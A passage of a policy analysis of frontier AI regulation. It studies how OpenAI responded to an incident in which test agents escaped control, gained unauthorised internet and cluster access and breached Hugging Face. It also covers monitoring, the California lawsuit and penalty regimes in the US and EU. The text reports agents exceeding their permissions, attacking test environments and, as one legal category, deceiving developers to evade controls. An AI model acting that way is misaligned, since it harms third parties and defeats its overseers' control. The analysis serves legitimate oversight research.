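| 28 September | News breaks that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida asks a court to halt its development work |
| 29 September | Signs the White House accord | A public interest group sues |
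| October | Extends its monitoring | METR reports gaps in the July monitoring system |
| 16 November | | California sues |

Public pressure grew quickly. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the attack, and the company promised a full technical report the next day, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) had already said in its first post that it would share more after its investigation, so the executives' demands may have led to a fuller report than it had planned.

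OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Most of the 2023 White House commitments lacked this kind of third-party verification.

OpenAI's own report disclosed that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not realise how serious this was. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish that, unless it expected the outside investigators to find it.

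### Changes inside the research programme

The most expensive changes affected OpenAI's research. Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

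OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses software to check a model's reasoning and actions for dangerous behaviour. The company had already been monitoring many of its training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

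By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring a test that uses $1 million of computing costs about $200,000.

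In October, OpenAI said it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August rule already covered the runs that used tools, so this change was smaller than it seems. METR published its criticism of the July system that month, so outside testing may have contributed to the extension.

The decision rule suggests why OpenAI had not monitored these tests earlier. Customers notice when a released model misbehaves, but outsiders rarely see an internal test. The chance that the public would learn of a failure and respond, *p*<sub>R</sub>, must have seemed low until the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, which was a reason to switch off some safeguards but not to forgo monitoring, since staff can watch a test without limiting what the model does.

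These changes affected OpenAI's practices as well as its documents, but most of the evidence for them comes from the company itself. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in July, but did not ask them to verify the pauses that followed.

### The pause on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

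Astra had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI based its decision to slow the model's release on new test results and expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown. This looks like a voluntary commitment changing conduct, since OpenAI first published the framework voluntarily in 2023, but by 2026 SB 53 also required the company to follow it. OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack only 17 days earlier, which made ignoring its own framework especially risky for its reputation.

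OpenAI had been less cautious in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on a narrow reading of the same framework. SB 53 was in force on both occasions, so the law alone can't explain the difference. Either the attack or the models' different abilities might explain it. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated "high", one level below "critical", and a critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

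By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was critical but that its safeguards were strong enough for release. It had built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests Astra behaved better, though OpenAI designed and ran the test and may have trained Astra to avoid this failure.

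Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Shelving a planned release is stronger evidence of changed conduct than publishing a policy. But Bonta was already investigating OpenAI, and a model that ignores its instructions would also disappoint customers, so the decision could have had several motives.

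### Asking for a stricter law

In August 2025, the month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI tried to limit what the state would require. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to testing with the federal government. Under its proposal, OpenAI could have met California's requirements through commitments it was already making.

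A year later, in a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add duties to SB 53. It said the law should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

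OpenAI reversed its position on state regulation, but not necessarily on safety rules in general. In its 2025 letter, it objected to overlapping requirements and argued that national bodies were better equipped to test models. In its 2026 request, it did not ask California to do that testing.

OpenAI announced its own monitoring rule three days before it asked the state to impose one. A similar legal duty would therefore have added little to its costs, while rivals without such monitoring would have had to pay to add it. The request cost OpenAI almost nothing, so it is weaker evidence of the company's priorities than the training pause.

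Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra requirements could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to more companies. If a monitoring system cost $20 million to build and added 20% to the computing costs it covered, a developer with $1 billion of those costs would pay $220 million for monitoring, or 22% of its computing costs. A developer with $50 million of those costs would pay $30 million, or 60%.

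Kimura's concern applies less to current law, because SB 53 does not require smaller developers to write a framework. OpenAI's 2025 letter had also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford. The objection would be strongest if legislators extended the new duties to small companies. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

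### What California alleges

Bonta had influence over OpenAI before the attack. In October 2025, after investigating its plan to restructure, he announced concessions from the company meant to ensure that it would prioritise safety (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The resulting agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' summary of Politico's reporting (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). After the attack, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

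Other legal threats came before the state's lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public, partly for public nuisance (PPC Land (2026)). On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the July attack. It wants the court to bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access. A recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

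In California's case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its testing created a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community at large. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an insecure environment without proper oversight.

California also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The incidents the state lists include attacks on the RubyGems software repository and the theft of data from Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its 28 July update, OpenAI had reported only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials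 on other services, but the two descriptions may not cover the same kinds of event.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company said the state was singling it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Similar failures at other laboratories would weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they would not show that its public assurances were accurate.

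The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a supporting role, because plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over breaches of other laws. The non-profit's suit does this with California's computer access and fraud statutes. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But in the complaint's introduction, he uses this allegation to argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

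That kind of case may be easier to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what it did, without first proving that the framework required a particular safeguard. This avoids the argument over ambiguous wording that arose in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Companies' voluntary statements can therefore help a state enforce the law, as Tech Policy Press predicted for the 2023 White House pledges.

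California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any gains from the alleged violations, and to fine it $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the fines total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counts one violation per misled user, and there were a million of them, the fines total $2.5 billion. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost the company more than either fine.

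### Which pressure came first?

OpenAI's first recorded step was to begin stopping the tests on 19 July, before it had linked the activity to Hugging Face and before customers or regulators knew it was responsible. The agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had an obvious interest in regaining control. This interest is part of *B* in the decision rule, the direct benefit of a practice. Direct benefit also helps explain the later monitoring, because a developer can't trust its test results if agents cheat or tamper with the test.

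But OpenAI had the same interest in May, when it did not respond adequately to the early warnings. The attack may have persuaded managers that a failure they had considered unlikely was a real danger. If so, OpenAI would have adopted some of the new practices even without outside pressure, but only after learning from a harmful mistake.

Reputational pressure best explains how OpenAI communicated. It disclosed its role after Hugging Face had announced the attack, promised its technical report as executives demanded details, and let outside investigators publish their own findings. By 29 July, according to Fortune, almost everyone in the AI industry wanted OpenAI to share more. Reputational pressure is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, though it could have affected how long the company kept its training runs on hold.

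Bonta sued after all these changes, so the lawsuit itself did not cause them, but the expectation of legal action could have. OpenAI had a binding agreement with Bonta, SB 53 was in force, and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI spoke. A company in that position has good reason to fix its systems before it has to explain to a court why it hasn't. OpenAI may also have hoped that announcing the pauses would help it in court.

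Legal pressure may have made OpenAI less open with the state. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted letters and other messages. If so, OpenAI had a reason to hold back, since a full list of incidents could help the state prove further violations. New York employers faced a similar risk when they decided whether to publish a poor bias audit. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore encourage a company to improve its safeguards but discourage it from disclosing its failures.

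Investors are the hardest group to connect to the changes. In June, OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares, so it had reason to show that it could control its agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company's request for tougher rules could help reassure investors as well as regulators. But delaying research also threatens growth, and the sequence of events includes no demand from investors. They may have pressed OpenAI in private, as investors often do at other companies, but there is little public evidence that they were the main cause.

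OpenAI changed its conduct before California announced its investigation, so formal enforcement was not necessary to start the changes. But OpenAI might not have made them if there had been no safety law. The attack also drew public attention, exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and showed its managers how dangerous the agents could be. Because these pressures arose at once, one company's timeline isn't enough to separate their effects.

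Other developers could provide a comparison. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents involving their own models, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or try to restrain them through prompts (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This suggests monitoring was common, but not that rivals expanded it because of the July attack.

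The most useful period for this comparison is the ten weeks between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the White House accord on 29 September, which committed six companies to monitoring. If rivals without a public scandal also paused training or began monitoring more tests in that period, damage to OpenAI's reputation could not explain their response. They would more likely have learned from OpenAI's mistake or expected new rules.

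## What the cases imply for frontier AI rules

OpenAI's response to the July attack does not show which kind of pressure, legal or reputational, would change the next developer's conduct, but legislators still have to write rules. The earlier cases offer some guidance on which duties to set, who should check compliance, what to publish, how large penalties should be, and how to combine law with pledges.

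### Duties that an outsider can check

Under the GDPR, German companies added the facts an inspector could check off a list to their privacy policies, but did not make the policies easier to read. SB 53 could lead AI developers to respond similarly, because it lets them write vague promises. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring things whose absence is obvious.

Zhu proposes one such requirement, an enumeration duty. A developer that revised its safety framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment. At present, a general remark about a whole group of commitments can satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. If a full list were required, a checker could compare the old and new frameworks and identify every material change missing from the list.

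Zhu's data give the idea some support. Companies that itemised more changes tended to leave fewer of them unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58), while the correlation with the length of the explanation was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few for a precise estimate. In one small Anthropic revision, a marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the written summaries published with it did not clearly identify two of them. The duty would also have to cover quiet replacements. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, two of which contained material changes.

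However, a developer could publish a perfect list of changes to a framework it does not follow. It could also make fewer specific promises so that it has fewer weakened ones to report. The list is therefore most useful to someone who also checks the developer's conduct. As Zhu points out, an auditor who sees only the current text will treat every weakened promise as the normal standard.

Outsiders also need to know which companies a law covers, and New York's hiring law left this unclear. Experts disagree even about which models exceed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says no current model meets this threshold, while *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites estimates that three models had passed it by May 2026. A law could avoid this uncertainty by making any developer near the threshold declare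 publicly whether it is covered.

### Paying for the checker

New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed that a duty outsiders can check is of little use if nobody checks it. California has no dedicated AI regulator, as Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* notes, so enforcement of SB 53 depends on an attorney general with many other laws to enforce.

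The EU's specialised body, the European Commission's AI Office, is small. It has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. If each cost €150,000 a year, 160 staff would cost €24 million a year, which is small compared with the revenue of the companies they would supervise.

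Larger budgets may not improve regulators' judgement. In Germany, there was only weak evidence that well-funded privacy authorities got firms to write more readable policies. Christoph also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that developers want to hire the same people. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with a panel of 60 outside experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

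A frontier AI regulator has an advantage over a privacy authority because it has few companies to watch. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

### Verifying claims and publishing failures

Responsible Care's outside auditors had no detectable effect on pollution, probably because they checked management systems instead of emissions. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, named an employer and a violation. These cases support using audits to test whether safeguards work, then publishing the specific failures the audits find.

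An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the audits among the provisions that legislators removed in response to opponents. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside tester who reports a danger.

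CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found no agreement on outside evaluation. New York legislators removed a requirement for it from the state's safety law, the RAISE Act, after fierce opposition, but Illinois made it compulsory. The EU Code requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, companies could use that last exception often.

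The threat of publication can make companies less open. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, and a developer that expects bad publicity may give its auditor less access. Publication can also help attackers. California's expert advisers warned that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after telling those who can fix them, and business groups opposed to parts of SB 53 quoted that warning.

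A law could partly meet both objections by requiring developers to publish every audit result but letting them withhold the technical details of a fault until they have fixed it. For example, the public might learn that a developer had left some tests unmonitored, and when it corrected this, but not how an agent could have exploited the gap. This would stop developers from publishing only favourable audits, though the regulator would still have to make sure auditors got full access.

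### How large a penalty has to be

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue. Even for a developer at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, it is 0.2%.

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups considered even $1 million excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

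The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's size. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For the developer in the example, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

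| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Amount in the example | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 and later amended | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $30 million | About 5 hours |
| US Senate bill by Schatz and Warner | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million if one violation lasts a year | About 16 hours |
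| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or 30% for a repeat offence | $100 million for a first offence, if training cost $1 billion | About 18 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

These are maximums, and most fines would be lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and SB 1047's penalties applied only when a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public.

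### Why detection matters as much as the fine

Suppose the developer in the example finds a fault, and delaying the model for a month would cost it $200 million. Under SB 53, releasing the model anyway would cost only $1 million more, even if the developer were certain to be punished. Under the EU ceiling, delaying would have the lower expected cost if the developer thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above 13%.

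If that chance is 5%, the expected fine is $75 million and the developer releases the model. If legislators could not improve detection, they would have to raise the maximum fine to $4 billion, or 8% of revenue, to change the decision.

A $1 million penalty can still enforce duties that are cheap and easy to check. If listing every change to a framework costs $100,000, a company has a financial reason to do it if the chance of a maximum fine exceeds 10%. SB 53's cap may therefore be high enough to enforce its publication duties but far too low to enforce its duty to follow the framework, because following it could require a costly delay.

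Firms face legal threats besides fines, as California's request for a court order against OpenAI shows. Christoph explains that the AI Office can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its revenue from that model in Europe, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine.

The AI Office has been able to investigate and fine companies since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The power to demand information makes violations more likely to be detected. A company can be fined just for refusing or giving a misleading answer, so it can't rely on silence as New York employers did. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding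 information at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 allows the full 3%.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission said on 1 September that dozens of companies had received them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

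Even after detecting a breach, a regulator may decide not to punish it. The GDPR had a higher maximum fine than the AI Act, but authorities issued few fines at first. Politics may also make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years.

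A regulator may not need to fine anyone to be taken seriously. Christoph argues that large platforms began to treat the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, as more than a formality once the European Commission opened investigations, although it issued no fines in the first year.

### Pledges as trials, and law for those who hold back

Voluntary pledges let companies and governments try a practice before it becomes law, as the Seoul pledge did with safety frameworks. A law can then protect careful companies from rivals that take fewer precautions, as pollution rules did for pulp mills. Anthropic made this argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

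The US government has started another trial. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreements with a federal testing centre. If the government records and shares the results, the trial could show legislators which tests find serious problems in time.

A law may preserve weak practice. CSIS found that state bills close to what the industry already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies may then cut back to the legal minimum, as India's most generous companies did and as Microsoft did when it began reviewing its framework less often.

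Regularly updating the rules would help, but SB 53 provides for little of this. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and companies. The legislature need not act on this advice, and the department has no similar duty to recommend stricter safety practices.

SB 53 may also fail to cover the companies that most need outside pressure, such as the Seoul signatories that never published a framework. California's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small developers, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. EU law is more flexible because the AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. But extending the law to more companies also raises costs for those that may pose little danger.

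### Where frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

An AI developer may do its most dangerous work on its own computers before it releases anything, so the public may not see the risk the way neighbours could see a pulp mill's foam on the water. SB 53 does little to make these internal risks visible to the public, because it keeps developers' reports on them confidential.

European law may have a larger gap. Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to the summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not cover them, the 3% ceiling would offer no protection against an attack like the one in July.

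Severe harm may also be too rare for reputational pressure to work. If carelessness gave a developer a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, about 99% of careless developers would still have a clean record after ten years, so customers and investors could not use past harm to tell them from careful ones. The other 1% would lose their reputations only after a catastrophe, when the damage might be irreparable.

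A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its owners expect to lose only $200 million a year, and by the decision rule they would spend no more than that on prevention. This limits the incentive from legal liability as much as the incentive from reputation, since a court cannot collect money a company does not have.

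Requiring developers to report near misses could provide earlier warnings. SB 53, as amended in September 2025, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, but three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to produce that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and is not known to have injured anyone, so it might not fit any of the four.

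Regulators may also struggle to judge what they receive. A workplace inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but even OpenAI had no definitive way to measure how independently one of its own models could work. A regulator that can't tell whether a company's tests were good enough can still check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

### Disclosure, licensing or voluntary standards

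Supporters of disclosure laws think governments should first find out what developers do. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, provided much of the reasoning for this approach. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li helped lead the work.

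The report recommended disclosure of risks and safeguards, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The report argued that AI developers also know the most about their products' risks, so governments need access to that knowledge.

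British companies cut their carbon emissions after they had to publish the figures, which shows that disclosure can change conduct. But readers could compare those figures, because a ton of carbon is the same at every company and outside verifiers had checked the numbers. Safety frameworks contain promises in each company's own words, so readers have much less to compare.

Critics of this approach want governments to set limits. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU Code, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Stanford Law School objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" and no power to prevent a dangerous release. The vetoed SB 1047 would have banned models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a board to oversee the rules. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

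A licence would address irreversible harm because the regulator decides before release whether to allow a model. Under strict liability, the developer decides, knowing it will have to pay for the damage. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it could create a false sense of security by ignoring small but dangerous models, and because it applied strict standards even to basic uses of large ones. Licensing also demands the most from regulators. Officials could measure a pulp mill's discharge, but a licensing body would have to judge whether a model was safe, and if it judged wrongly, it would certify a dangerous model as safe.

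Others prefer voluntary standards because companies can change them quickly. The AI Act, by contrast, entered into force in August 2024, two years before the Commission could fine a model developer. A compute threshold can also become outdated. CSIS notes that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might prove safe, while more efficient training might give smaller models the same abilities. Companies quickly wrote frameworks for the Seoul pledge, which is the best evidence for this view in the cases so far. The best evidence against it is that few signatories of the 2023 White House pledges published proof of their more expensive practices.

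The argument that law moves too slowly is strongest against rules that specify a particular test or technical method. It is much weaker against duties to report incidents, list changes or answer a regulator's questions, because companies can improve their methods and still comply.

### Proposals in Congress

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One measure would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Another proposal, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026)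 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

Three other proposals show how far the camps still differ:

- **Audits.** In June, the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
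- **Power to block models.** Senate negotiators want to create a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws too, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **A permanent regulator.** The senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with the daily fines shown in the table above, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

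A federal law would bind developers in every state, so a careful company would have less reason to fear a careless American rival. But if Congress suspended state laws before a federal body had the staff to check compliance, the chance of detecting violations could fall for several years.

Overriding state laws could also end useful experiments. CSIS describes the states as test beds for federal policy, and Illinois has adopted the outside evaluation requirement that California dropped. Since the largest developers operate in both states, simply comparing the two would reveal little. Researchers could learn more by recording what developers do before and after the Illinois requirement takes effect, provided Congress leaves it in force long enough.
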